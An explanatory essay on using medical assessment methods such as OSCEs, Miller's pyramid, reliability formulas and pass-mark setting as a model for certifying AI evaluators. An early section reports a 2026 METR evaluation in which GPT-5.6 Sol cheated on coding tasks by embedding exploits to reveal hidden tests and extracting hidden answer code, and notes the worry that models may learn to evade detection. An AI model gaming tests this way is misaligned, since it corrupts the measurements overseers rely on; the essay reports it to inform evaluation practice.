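# Medical Assessment of Clinical Judgment as a Model for Certifying AI Auditors

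## What certifying judgment means in medicine and in AI evaluation

In medical certification, a professional body or public authority confirms that a doctor is competent to practise. Written exams can test much of what a doctor knows, but they are less effective at testing clinical judgment, which means deciding what is wrong with a patient and what to do when the information is incomplete and no rule settles the case. To assess judgment, medicine has turned to competency-based assessment, which certifies people on what they have shown they can do rather than on time served or courses taken. Its tools include the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through timed, simulated clinical tasks, and the entrustable professional activity (EPA), a defined unit of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown the competence to do it. Both are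 used alongside a long apprenticeship in which supervision gradually decreases.

AI evaluators, the people who test AI models and judge what the results show, also make decisions that no rule settles. No certificate yet appears to attest to their judgment. Whether one could be based on medicine's methods depends partly on what evaluators do, and an evaluation from June 2026 is a good example of that work.

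### An evaluation that turned on judgment

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day.

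The model cheated, and METR detected this more often than for any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

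| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper bound was more than a year of nonstop work.

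An evaluator who only followed the standard rule would have reported 11.3 hours and broken no procedure. METR published all three figures and wrote that it considered none of them robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR had no rule for how much weight to give a developer's own scores when the independent test failed to produce a robust figure.

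METR also had to judge what the misbehaviour meant. The cheating was fairly overt, and OpenAI had caught and shared related incidents, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A scoring rule that awards points for fewer bad incidents would reward that drop even if it were a reason for concern.

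Much of an evaluator's skill goes into elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of through prompts, tools, scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it run commands and work in steps) or further training. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the evaluator did not find the set-up in which it can. The set-up can also affect conduct. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Doctors face a similar problem, because what a patient reports depends partly on how well the doctor asks. No score proves that the evaluator has found the model's best performance, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop looking.

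### Why a checklist misses part of it

A checklist works well when a task has one right path. *It does not have to be either or!* (Rotthoff, Kadmon and Harendza, 2021) gives two versions of an exam task about the same simulated patient, a 34-year-old with asthma. In the first, the candidate learns beforehand that the patient has a dry cough and sudden breathlessness, and receives three instructions that an examiner can tick off: take a history, examine the lungs and suggest further tests. In the second, the candidate learns only that a 34-year-old has come to the clinic for the first time, and must reach a working diagnosis and suggest further tests.

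The patient is the same in both versions, but the writer of the first has already done much of the candidate's thinking. In the second, the candidate has to choose what to ask and what to do first. A candidate may also read part of the history differently than the examiner expected, and arrive at another hypothesis and other tests. A checklist built around the expected path would mark that candidate down even if the reasoning was sound.

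Some tasks also change while the candidate is working. Rotthoff and his co-authors describe a patient with raised cholesterol for whom the guideline allows either a drug or monitoring combined with reducing other risk factors. The patient's preference may change as the doctor explains the risk of a heart attack or stroke and they build some trust, so the doctor has to adapt, and nobody can write down the correct sequence of steps in advance.

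Rotthoff and colleagues report complaints from examiners that the summed item scores of a highly structured OSCE do not necessarily show the abilities the exam is meant to assess. Research has not yet confirmed that someone who acquires each piece of knowledge, skill and attitude separately ends up competent overall. An experienced assessor can give an overall verdict instead, but the result then depends more on the assessor's subjective judgment, raters need training, and attempts to standardize complex simulations have produced ambiguous evidence that the results predict performance. Rotthoff and colleagues recommend using both approaches and choosing the mix according to the complexity of the task.

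That also seems a sensible starting point for AI evaluation. An assessor could use a checklist to confirm that an evaluator recorded the model version, flagged the cheating runs and computed the interval correctly, but would find it hard to confirm with a checklist that the evaluator was right to distrust the answer.

### Miller's pyramid

If no single test captures judgment, a certifying body needs several and must know what each can show. The usual framework comes from *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990) by George Miller, an American medical educator. According to *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019), Miller thought medical schools relied too much on testing knowledge and not enough on assessing how students would behave in a real consultation. He proposed a pyramid with four levels, each requiring its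 own methods of assessment. The entries for AI evaluators below are illustrations and do not come from any existing exam.

| Level | A doctor | An AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Picks the common causes of sudden breathlessness in a multiple-choice paper | Defines a 50% time horizon and a confidence interval |
| Knows how | Reads a written case with history, findings and test results, and works out a likely diagnosis and first treatment | Reads a written account of a test run, and explains whether the model cheated and how each scoring rule would move the result |
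| Shows how | Takes a history from a standardized patient, a person trained to portray the same case in the same way to every candidate | Tests an unfamiliar model under exam conditions and finds the exploit in its logs |
| Does | Treats patients in an ordinary clinic | Runs a real evaluation before a model's release and defends the conclusions |

An examiner controls the case at the lower three levels of the pyramid, while the top level, "does", is the job itself. *Assessment of professional competence*, a review of the research, describes a field that has moved up the pyramid over several decades. Methods for the lower three levels might count as established technology, whereas current work concentrates on "does" and takes place mostly in the workplace.

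Critics called Miller's pyramid static because it leaves out the changing conditions of a real workplace. *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (Cruess et al., 2016) added a fifth level at the top, "is", for the values and attitudes of someone who has become a member of the profession. *Entrustment Decision Making* (ten Cate, Carraccio et al., 2021) extended the top towards the decision to trust a trainee with work.

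METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol belongs at the "does" level, since METR was evaluating a new model under a confidentiality agreement with its developer, and nobody had an answer key. An exam could assess evaluators only up to the "shows how" level, because assessing "does" requires observing real work.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates, on a scale from 0 to 1:

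reliability = variance from real differences ÷ (variance from real differences + variance from error)

Error here means anything that moves a score without reflecting ability, such as a severe examiner or an easy case. Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. If 80 of that variance comes from real differences in ability, reliability is 0.8. The typical error in one person's score is then the square root of the remaining 20, or about 4.5 points. If the pass mark is 60, a candidate who scores 63 may well have a true level below it.

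Longer exams are more reliable because errors partly cancel out. If one case has a reliability of 0.2, the standard formula for lengthening a test (Spearman–Brown) gives about 0.71 for ten comparable cases and 0.83 for twenty. Using many cases matters a great deal when testing judgment, because doing well on one case only weakly predicts doing well on another. Researchers call this case specificity, and *Assessment of professional competence* states, "Competence is specific, not generic".

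Reliability also depends on who sits the exam. The same set of cases will produce a lower reliability figure when the candidates are all about equally good, because there are fewer real differences to detect. This could happen with a small, highly selected pool of AI evaluators.

A high reliability figure does not show that an exam measures the right thing. For example, an exam could rank AI evaluators very reliably by typing speed. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular use of a score. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as an argument, in which a chain of evidence leads from an observed score to a decision in four steps. The argument can fail at any of these steps.

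A hypothetical certificate states that its holder can test a new model for dangerous capabilities and report the result without supervision. To earn it, candidates spend two days examining twelve prepared models.

The first step, scoring, turns the candidate's performance into a mark. The certifying body has to show that marks record the performance accurately and do not depend on which examiner gave them. It also needs a defensible answer key, which the GPT-5.6 Sol results could not easily supply because experts might reasonably disagree about them. One remedy is to use a planted-fault model, which is deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour or ability, so that the examiner knows what there is to find.

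The generalization step concerns whether the candidate would have scored about the same on twelve other models. Most of the evidence on reliability is about this step. Rotthoff and colleagues stress that even a perfect result here, based on a sample of test cases, shows only how the candidate would perform on tests of that kind, not in the real world.

Extrapolation, the inference from performance on a test to performance in real work, is usually the hardest step to support. Rotthoff and colleagues give the example of a student who can draw blood from a plastic model in a skills station but may not manage it on a real patient with poor veins. Until someone compares the two, it is only an assumption that the skill transfers. For the imaginary certificate, the certifying body would have to follow candidates into their work to see whether those who find planted faults in two days also find unplanned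 ones over several weeks, in an AI model that behaves in ways nobody designed.

The last step is the decision, which Rotthoff and colleagues call interpretation. Somebody sets a pass mark and decides what a pass permits. If the mark is too lenient, evaluators who will miss dangerous capabilities get through, and if it is too strict, it excludes competent people from a field that may have few of them. The same score might be high enough to let someone work under supervision but far too low to let them work alone.

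Strengthening one step can weaken another. Standardizing an exam makes the marks more objective and reliable, which helps scoring and generalization, but it can also make the exam less like real work, which weakens extrapolation. A certifying body that reports only a reliability coefficient has defended only the step that is easiest to defend.

### Certificates, licences and accreditation

A certificate is a statement by some body that a person has met a standard. On its own it gives no legal right, and people without one may be free to do the same work. A licence is permission from a public authority to do work that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, a doctor needs a licence from a state medical board to practise. Certification in a specialty comes from a separate professional board and is formally voluntary, although many hospitals require it. Accreditation applies to organisations.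 An accrediting body confirms that a medical school or training programme meets its requirements, but does not confirm that any particular graduate is competent.

These instruments apply to different parties. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* reports that when Canadian national bodies strengthened their patient safety expectations in accreditation standards and OSCE plans, many schools quickly introduced new courses and simulation cases to avoid problems with accreditation or the exams.

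The distinction matters for AI because evaluators rarely work alone. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formalized process and an evaluation as the testing procedure underneath it. An AI auditor is therefore a person or organisation engaged to independently assess an AI system, though California law limits the term to those who conduct audits tied to compliance with state law. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 12 gave details of the auditors' expertise, and only 3 gave details of their background, such as a track record of earlier evaluations. Certificates could fill some of that gap, since readers would at least know that the people involved had met a standard.

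Certifying individual auditors would not make them independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. OpenAI would still have had that right if every member of METR's staff had been certified. Accreditation rules for auditing organisations, the contract or the law might limit it.

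### Medical training as a model in writing about AI

Several authors have applied ideas from medical training to AI, mostly to assess the AI itself. Vokinger, Soled and Abdulnour apply competency-based medical education to the regulation of AI systems. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license clinical AI much as states license practitioners. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, they would ideally like a new federal digital licensing board, with selected health systems as implementation centres and state medical boards in charge of continuing oversight and discipline.

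In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It raises the possibility of a competency assessment broadly inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated, in which a device would first go through benchmark tests and then through confirmation in clinical settings. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency would assess the finished product as users encounter it, not just the underlying model. None of this is policy, and the FDA's page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

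All of these proposals would assess the AI system itself. Certifying the people who test AI systems is a separate use of the same medical ideas, and support for one use doesn't necessarily extend to the other. Both, however, need a reference standard. The FDA asks what it should compare a device with, and Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options, a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". AI evaluation has had much less time than medicine to form a consensus that an exam for evaluators could use.

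In other respects the analogy suits human evaluators better than machines. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, adapt entrustment to AI tools used in teaching, building on an earlier proposal by Gin and colleagues. They sort the tools' functions into six levels, from those that schools should not hand over at all, such as unreviewed grading, up to support for high-stakes decisions about learners. They also say that an AI system, unlike a trainee, does not learn from a supervisor's correction, carries no accountability, and may get worse without warning when its developer updates it. A trainee evaluator does learn from correction and can answer for a mistake, but the models they examine can change without warning. Asthma will look much the same in five years, whereas an evaluator who qualified on one generation of models may find that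 the next one cheats in ways that no earlier case prepared them for.

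## Structured clinical exams with simulated patients

An OSCE gives every candidate the same series of short clinical tasks, so the result depends less on which patient and examiner a candidate happens to meet. It tests the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid. Medical schools around the world use it, and researchers have studied it for almost fifty years.

### Harden's circuit

In the clinical exams of British medical schools in the early 1970s, two examiners usually tested a student on a few patients. An easy patient or a strict pair of examiners could decide the result, and the examiners did not watch the student take a history. In 1975 Ronald Harden, a medical educator who worked in Glasgow and then Dundee, published an alternative with three colleagues. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, recalls that its name came two years later,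 from his own diploma dissertation in Dundee. In June 1977 over 100 final-year students there took a 20-station surgery exam in one morning. Gleeson had drawn on the "steeplechase", a histology exam in which students moved along a row of microscopes and everyone saw the same slides.

In Harden's version, students rotated through 16 stations on a hospital ward and spent five minutes at each. At odd-numbered stations they carried out a procedure, and at even-numbered ones they answered questions about what they had just found. They could not go back, so they could not use the questions as hints about what to look for. A full rotation took 85 minutes, and two rotations were enough to examine 32 students.

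At one station, students read that a patient came into hospital 24 hours ago with acute breathlessness. They have five minutes to take her history. A doctor they do not know plays the patient, Elizabeth Henderson, a 23-year-old nurse. In the script, Henderson has had asthma since childhood, uses an inhaler, smokes 10 to 15 cigarettes a day and has never been in hospital before. Her general practitioner gave her an injection, but she was still breathless.

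Suppose the candidate asks about the attack, the asthma and the treatment, and then time runs out. The next station has a list of statements to mark as true or false, including that the patient uses an inhaler, that she smokes 10 to 15 cigarettes a day and that this is her third admission with a similar attack. A right answer earns a mark, a wrong one loses a mark and a blank scores nothing. The candidate gets the inhaler right but never asked about smoking or earlier admissions, so has to guess those answers or leave them blank. All 33 students who took this station answered correctly about the inhaler, but 17 did so about earlier admissions and 11 about smoking.

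The station measured how thoroughly students collected facts. They did not have to decide what was wrong with Elizabeth Henderson or what to do about it. Another station came closer to testing judgment, because students studied a short history and a chest X-ray showing a small pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), then answered questions that included whether to admit the patient. An OSCE therefore tests judgment only if its stations require decisions.

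Harden and his colleagues also compared the results with a written multiple-choice exam. Among the 33 students who took the structured exam, clinical and written marks correlated at 0.63. Among 66 classmates who took the traditional clinical exam in two groups, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.21. This could mean that luck affected marks on the structured exam less, since luck weakens correlations. It could also mean that the structured exam tested more of the same knowledge as the written exam, especially as both used multiple-choice questions.

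The structured exam made it easier to see why a student had failed. Of seven students who failed in one sitting, three were generally weak, two had trouble recognizing and interpreting findings, one had poor examination technique, and one struggled mainly with the cardiovascular system. A single mark from two examiners would not have separated these problems.

### Building the exam

Exam committees usually start with a blueprint, a grid with skills along one side and clinical problems along the other. Khan, Gaunt and colleagues (2013), in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, give an example with ten questions. Four test clinical examination, three test procedures and three test history taking, across acute medicine, paediatrics, geriatrics and ear, nose and throat problems. The grid lets the committee see what it has left out of an exam, which could otherwise easily have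 five stations on the heart and none on children.

An examiner then writes each station to a template. The candidate's instructions explain what role they are playing, what has already happened to the patient, what they should do and what they can skip to save time. The examiner's instructions list what to reveal only on request, such as blood results. Other examiners review the draft, and the committee tries out the station before it counts towards anyone's result. Some committees do this by including a trial station in a real exam. They tell candidates that one station will not affect their result, but not which one.

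The committee also has to choose and prepare the patients. If the task is to detect a heart murmur, it needs a real patient who has one. If the task is only to examine a heart properly, a healthy volunteer will do. History-taking and communication stations generally need someone who has learned a role, often an actor when the task is to break bad news. The script covers the patient's symptoms, background and worries, the questions to ask the candidate, and what to hold back. If the person playing the patient mentions smoking to one candidate but waits for the next to ask, the second candidate gets a harder test.

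Khan and colleagues cite an estimate that training a simulated patient for a role may take up to 15 hours, although there is no consensus on how long it should take. Trainers can film the performance and have an independent group check it, or try out the simulated patient in a mock exam first. Examiners also train, typically by marking mock exams or recordings and discussing how to use the scoring scheme.

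These exams take many people to run. *How to measure the quality of the OSCE* (Pell, Fuller and colleagues, 2010) describes a final-year exam at the University of Leeds with 20 stations, spread over two days and four centres. An exam of this kind typically involves about 250 candidates, 500 examiners, and 150 simulated patients and healthy volunteers. Each candidate gets roughly three hours of testing.

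### Checklists and global ratings

An examiner can score a station with a checklist of expected actions or with a global rating, a grade for the whole performance. Harden's examiners used both for one heart examination. Their checklist included turning the patient onto the left side, and they rated general proficiency on a five-point scale.

Checklist scores are not necessarily more reliable than global ratings, even though checklists seem more objective. In the 1990s, Regehr and colleagues compared the two methods with 53 surgical residents (doctors training in a specialty) with one to six years of training. The residents operated on models at eight 15-minute stations, and two surgeons marked each station. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for the global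 ratings given alone and 0.89 for those given after a checklist.

Regehr and colleagues also tested how well the scores predicted a resident's level of training. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The results were very similar for predicting independent evaluations of the finished operations. They concluded that experts' global ratings were the better measure for a final exam and that filling in a checklist first did not improve those ratings.

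The problem with checklists is more serious when the task is diagnosis. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each interviewed two standardized patients for 15 minutes, and an examiner scored the interview with both a yes-or-no checklist and a global rating. The family physicians scored highest on the global ratings but lower than the residents and the students on the checklists.

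A likely reason is that experienced doctors form a hypothesis early and stop asking questions whose answers would no longer change their minds. A student with no strong hypothesis keeps asking the questions on the list and gets a mark for each one. Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002), in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, used videotaped interviews and groups of the same sizes to study what the experts did instead. The experts spent about a third of their interviews giving information, making empathic comments and summarizing, none of which earns credit on a checklist that counts questions.

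This is a serious fault in an exam meant to certify judgment, because knowing what to leave out is part of judgment. But the finding may not apply to every OSCE. The 1999 study used only two interviews, both about mental health problems. Internal medicine residents in their first four years produced a different pattern in a nine-station exam held three times. Only one of the 27 stations had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

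Checklists can also be better than the ones Hodges and colleagues criticized. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, distinguish lists that reward thoroughness from lists restricted to items that help separate competing diagnoses. Earlier research on physical examination had found that scores from the restricted lists generalized better to other cases. For a breathless patient, a restricted list might give credit for comparing the breath sounds on both sides of the chest, which helps tell asthma from a collapsed lung, but not for routine questions that would have the same answer in either case.

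A practical drawback of global ratings is that they need expert examiners. Khan and colleagues cite research in which examiners who were not physicians agreed well with physicians on checklist scores but not on global ratings. Organizers who rely on global ratings therefore can't hand much of the marking to cheaper staff. The need for experts would also constrain a young field such as AI evaluation, where experienced examiners might be hard to find.

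*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (2023) looks at a compromise in which examiners give separate grades for broad areas of performance. These grades correlated with the checklist scores, both methods were reasonably consistent, and the paper concludes that no single way of scoring an OSCE is best. That seems right for undergraduate exams, where examiners often need to know whether a student can carry out the basic steps. The case for global ratings is stronger when candidates are experienced and can be assumed to know those steps.

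### Setting the pass mark

If a committee passes a fixed share of the candidates or sets the mark relative to the group's average, someone might pass only because they took the exam alongside a weak group. Khan and colleagues note that licensing exams usually avoid such relative standards, since they have to establish that a doctor is safe to practise. The Angoff method sets a fixed standard instead. Before the exam, experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each item. The method was meant for written tests, however, and may not suit a practical exam.

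Borderline regression sets a station's pass mark from the examiners' scoring of candidates on the day. Each examiner fills in a checklist and separately gives an overall grade, which at Leeds runs from 0 (clear fail) through 1 (borderline) and 2 (clear pass) to 4 (excellent pass). The exam team plots every candidate's checklist score against their grade and fits a straight line through the points. The pass mark is the checklist score that the line predicts for a borderline grade.

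As an illustration, suppose a station has 30 checklist marks and the fitted line is:

checklist score = 11 + 4 × grade

A borderline grade is 1, so the pass mark is 15. A candidate with 14 marks fails the station even if the examiner gave them a clear pass, because the line reflects all the candidates' grades and no single examiner's grade decides a result. The committee can add the station pass marks to get a pass mark for the whole exam.

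The simpler borderline group method uses only the scores of candidates who received a borderline grade, and Pell and colleagues say it needs at least 20 of them. Regression uses every candidate's score and works even if nobody is graded borderline. Critics worry that a few outliers could tilt the regression line, but in the Leeds exam, removing them changed the overall pass mark by less than 0.2%.

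The graph also helps to identify faulty stations. At one Leeds station on practical and legal skills, checklist scores and overall grades shared 70% of their variation. At a new station about a needlestick injury, the figure was only 40%. Some candidates there earned many of the checklist marks, but the examiners still failed them outright. Either the checklist left out something important, or the examiners were penalising candidates for something that should not have counted. The committee has to look at the station to find out which.

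Besides a high enough total score, Leeds requires candidates to pass a minimum number of stations and get a minimum number of acceptable ratings from patients. The station minimum keeps excellent communication from making up for incompetence everywhere else. Requiring a pass at every station would be far too strict, because the average candidate failed about three of the 20. Between 15 and 54 of the 241 candidates failed each station.

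Borderline regression suits a medical school with hundreds of students. If an exam for AI evaluators had a dozen candidates a year, each regression line would be fitted to only a dozen points, and one odd grade could move the pass mark substantially. The organisers would probably have to combine several years of results or ask experts to set the standard in advance.

### Why more stations help more than more examiners

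A candidate who does very well with a breathless patient may do badly with a dizzy one. Khan and colleagues identify this case specificity as a major cause of poor reliability in OSCEs. Newble's *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (2004) stresses that an exam must be long to be highly reliable.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how long. If one station has reliability r, then the reliability of an exam with n comparable stations is:

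reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If one station has an illustrative reliability of 0.15, a 12-station exam has a reliability of (12 × 0.15) / (1 + 11 × 0.15) = 1.8 / 2.65, or about 0.68. At ten minutes per station, a reliability of 0.80 would require about 23 stations and nearly four hours of testing, while 0.90 would require 51 stations and eight and a half hours.

Adding examiners helps less than adding stations, because a second examiner at the same station still sees the candidate deal with the same case. Suppose the scores at one station have a variance of 100, of which 15 comes from differences in general ability, 45 from how well each candidate handles this case, and 40 from the examiner. These numbers are invented, but they match a station reliability of 0.15. A second examiner halves only the examiner's part. Doubling the number of stations halves both sources of error, provided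 that a different examiner marks each one.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 12 stations, one examiner at each | 0.68 |
| 12 stations, two examiners at each | 0.73 |
| 12 stations, unlimited examiners at each | 0.80 |
| 24 stations, one examiner at each | 0.81 |

The second and fourth designs need the same number of examiners, but the one with more stations is clearly more reliable. It is even slightly more reliable than 12 stations with unlimited examiners. However, it takes more work to set up, since somebody has to write 12 more stations, train the patients and find the rooms.

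Examiners still affect scores. At individual stations in the Leeds exam, between 20% and 47% of the variation in scores was between groups of candidates who had met different examiners. Much of this evens out if candidates meet a new examiner at each station, but not if one exam centre has strict examiners throughout. Candidates there would score low at every station, which would look like a consistent lack of ability and could raise the reliability figure. Pell and colleagues therefore warn against judging an exam by that figure alone.

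Published results are broadly in line with the illustrative value. Khan and colleagues regard a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8 as acceptable for a high-stakes exam and recommend 14 to 18 stations of five to ten minutes. With 0.15 per station, the formula gives 0.71 for 14 stations and 0.76 for 18. The Leeds exam reached 0.754 with 20 stations, which implies about 0.13 per station, so it would need about 26 stations to reach 0.80. Pell and colleagues think a medical school's own exam cannot reach the often quoted target of 0.9, partly because its stations carry different numbers of marks.

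The surgical exam that Regehr and colleagues studied did much better. Its eight checklists together had a reliability of 0.79, which implies about 0.32 per station. But its stations lasted 15 minutes and all tested surgical technique, and its candidates ranged from beginners to sixth-year residents. These conditions make it easier to separate strong candidates from weak ones than in a certifying exam, where most candidates are at about the same stage.

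Many OSCEs are probably not reliable enough. Chumley, in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, agreed with a critical review that many institutions may be running OSCEs without adequate reliability, and that research had not established their validity. Short exams are still used for certification. Di, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination*, analyse a six-station exam for nuclear medicine physicians in Beijing. Six stations with a reliability of 0.15 each would give an overall reliability of only 0.51. The exam's average scores from 2019 to 2024 ranged from about 86 to 93 points, with standard deviations below 3 points every year. When candidates' scores are this close together, small errors can easily change their order, though this matters less if everyone is well above the pass mark.

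### Retakes

An unreliable exam can fail a competent candidate, so fairness usually requires a second chance. But retakes also help candidates who should not pass. Suppose someone is slightly below the standard and has a 30% chance of passing each attempt. If their ability does not change, they have a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If attempts are unlimited, almost anyone near the pass mark who can afford to keep trying will eventually pass.

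The committee also needs new stations for each retake, because candidates remember the old ones and talk to each other. This is one reason medical schools maintain secure banks of stations. Some schools use sequential testing, in which everybody takes a first set of stations, and only those with doubtful results take a second and are judged on both sets together. With the illustrative value of 0.15, two sets of 12 stations give a combined reliability of 0.81, whereas a conventional retake would discard the first result and rely on the second set alone, at 0.68. Sequential testing reserves the extra stations for the candidates who are hardest to judge, but the school has to explain to candidates that the first set still counts.

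### What a pass predicted for surgical residents

Even if an exam has reliable scores and a defensible pass mark, people who pass may not do better at work. In *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency*, De Montbrun and colleagues (2017) examined this question at the University of Toronto, where 133 first-year surgical residents took an eight-station exam in simulated surgical technique between 2002 and 2012. The exam had no pass mark at the time. The researchers later applied three, using the borderline group method, borderline regression and the contrasting groups method, which sets the pass mark at the score that best separates candidates whom examiners judged competent from the rest.

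They then compared residents who would have passed with those who would have failed, using technical skills ratings from later years. Several supervisors on different rotations gave these ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Second year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with ratings available | 109 | 76 |
| Median rating, passed | 4.17 to 4.22 | 4.00 to 4.10 |
| Median rating, failed | 3.83 to 3.94 | 3.67 to 3.78 |
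| Pass marks showing a statistically significant difference | all three | contrasting groups only |

The ranges reflect the three pass marks. Residents who passed went on to receive higher ratings than those who failed, whichever mark was used, but the gap was only about a third of a point. Even the residents who failed had median ratings well above 3, which the form described as competent. Supervisors rarely give low ratings, so the real gap in skill might be larger than the gap in ratings.

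Nobody had set a pass mark when the residents took the exam, so supervisors could not have been influenced by knowing who had passed. But the study lost many residents between the exam and the fourth year, which made differences harder to detect and may have changed the mix of people in the comparison. It also compared one opinion of technical skill with another. The researchers planned to study performance in real operations and patient outcomes later. Stronger evidence would link exam scores to complaints or deaths, and such studies exist for other medical exams.

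This is useful evidence for the extrapolation step in Kane's validity argument, because the exam and the ratings came from different settings and were at least a year apart. It is weaker evidence about clinical judgment, because tying a knot on a model is much more like tying one in surgery than interviewing an actor is like diagnosing a patient with an unknown condition. The exam also seems better suited to finding residents who need extra help, the main use the researchers suggest, than to deciding who may become a surgeon.

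### The end of the US clinical skills exam

The best-known exam of this type was Step 2 Clinical Skills (Step 2 CS), a now-discontinued part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). From 2004, most doctors seeking a licence in the United States had to pass it. Candidates saw 12 standardized patients for 15 minutes each and wrote up their findings after each one. They had to meet separate standards for gathering and interpreting information, communication, and spoken English.

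By 2020 the exam fee was about $1,300 for students at US schools, and candidates also had to travel to one of five cities. In the exam's last years, about 95% of students from US and Canadian medical schools passed on the first attempt, compared with roughly three quarters of graduates from other schools.

Critics argued that Step 2 CS was too expensive for an exam that identified so few people. At a fee of $1,300 and a failure rate of 5%, US students paid about $26,000 in fees for each first-time failure. If nine out of ten of those students passed on their second attempt, the cost was about $260,000 for each student who failed twice, not counting travel or retake fees. Most US medical schools already ran their own OSCEs, and Step 2 CS gave candidates little feedback they could use to improve. Students at Harvard Medical School started a petition against the exam in 2016, and thousands of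 people signed it.

Supporters thought that patients deserved an independent check, because a medical school has reasons not to fail a student it has taught for four years and a written exam cannot show whether a doctor listens. They could also point out that a high pass rate does not prove an exam useless, since candidates prepare for it and schools teach for it. Gleeson, who regrets the decision to end Step 2 CS, makes the general point that assessment drives what schools teach. On this view, the exam also benefited students who passed comfortably, and a calculation of cost per failure leaves that benefit out. The size of the benefit is hard to estimate because nearly every US student had to take the exam, which left no obvious comparison group.

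The USMLE suspended Step 2 CS in March 2020 because the pandemic made it unsafe to bring candidates and actors together in small rooms. It first planned to relaunch the exam in a revised form, but in January 2021 it ended the exam permanently. That decision came after years of argument about whether the exam was worth its cost.

No national exam with standardized patients has replaced it. US medical schools are responsible for assessing their own students' clinical skills, and the USMLE's remaining computer-based exams test some clinical reasoning and knowledge of communication. Graduates of foreign schools can meet the clinical skills requirement in several ways, including an existing licence to practise abroad, confirmation from an approved school, or direct observation by licensed physicians. They also take an English test designed for health professionals. Most of these routes rely on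 the judgment of people who have trained or supervised the doctor. This is cheaper than a national exam but gives up the identical cases and independent examiners that Harden's design was meant to provide.

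## Written tests of judgment under uncertainty

A written exam needs no actors, and candidates can get through many more cases in an hour than at the stations of an OSCE. The number of cases matters because performance on one case predicts so little about performance on the next. But most written exams, including the US certification exam in internal medicine, use multiple-choice questions with a single best answer. Writers of such questions usually discard any on which experts disagree, which removes many of the situations that call for judgment.

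Key-features problems and script concordance tests are designed to test decisions rather than recall. They belong to the "knows how" level of Miller's pyramid because the candidate reads about a patient someone else has already questioned and examined.

### Key-features problems

Georges Bordage and Gordon Page developed the key-features problem after a 1984 medical education conference in Cambridge. Older written simulations took candidates through a whole case and gave credit for thoroughness, which left time for only a few cases. Bordage and Page proposed scoring only the key features, meaning the few decisions that are critical to resolving the case and where candidates are likely to go wrong. The Medical Council of Canada later added such problems to its national qualifying exam.

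As an illustration, suppose a 26-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pain in her lower abdomen that began this morning. She felt faint when she stood up. Her last period was seven weeks ago, which she says is not unusual for her. The exam committee decides that this case has three key features:

- suspecting an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding
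- ordering a pregnancy test straight away
- calling the surgical team, and not sending her for a scan, once the test is positive and her blood pressure is falling

The first question asks candidates to write down up to three possible diagnoses. The second asks them to choose up to two immediate steps from a long list. The third gives the test result and the new blood pressure and asks what to do now. Candidates must not be able to go back and change their earlier answers once they have seen this information.

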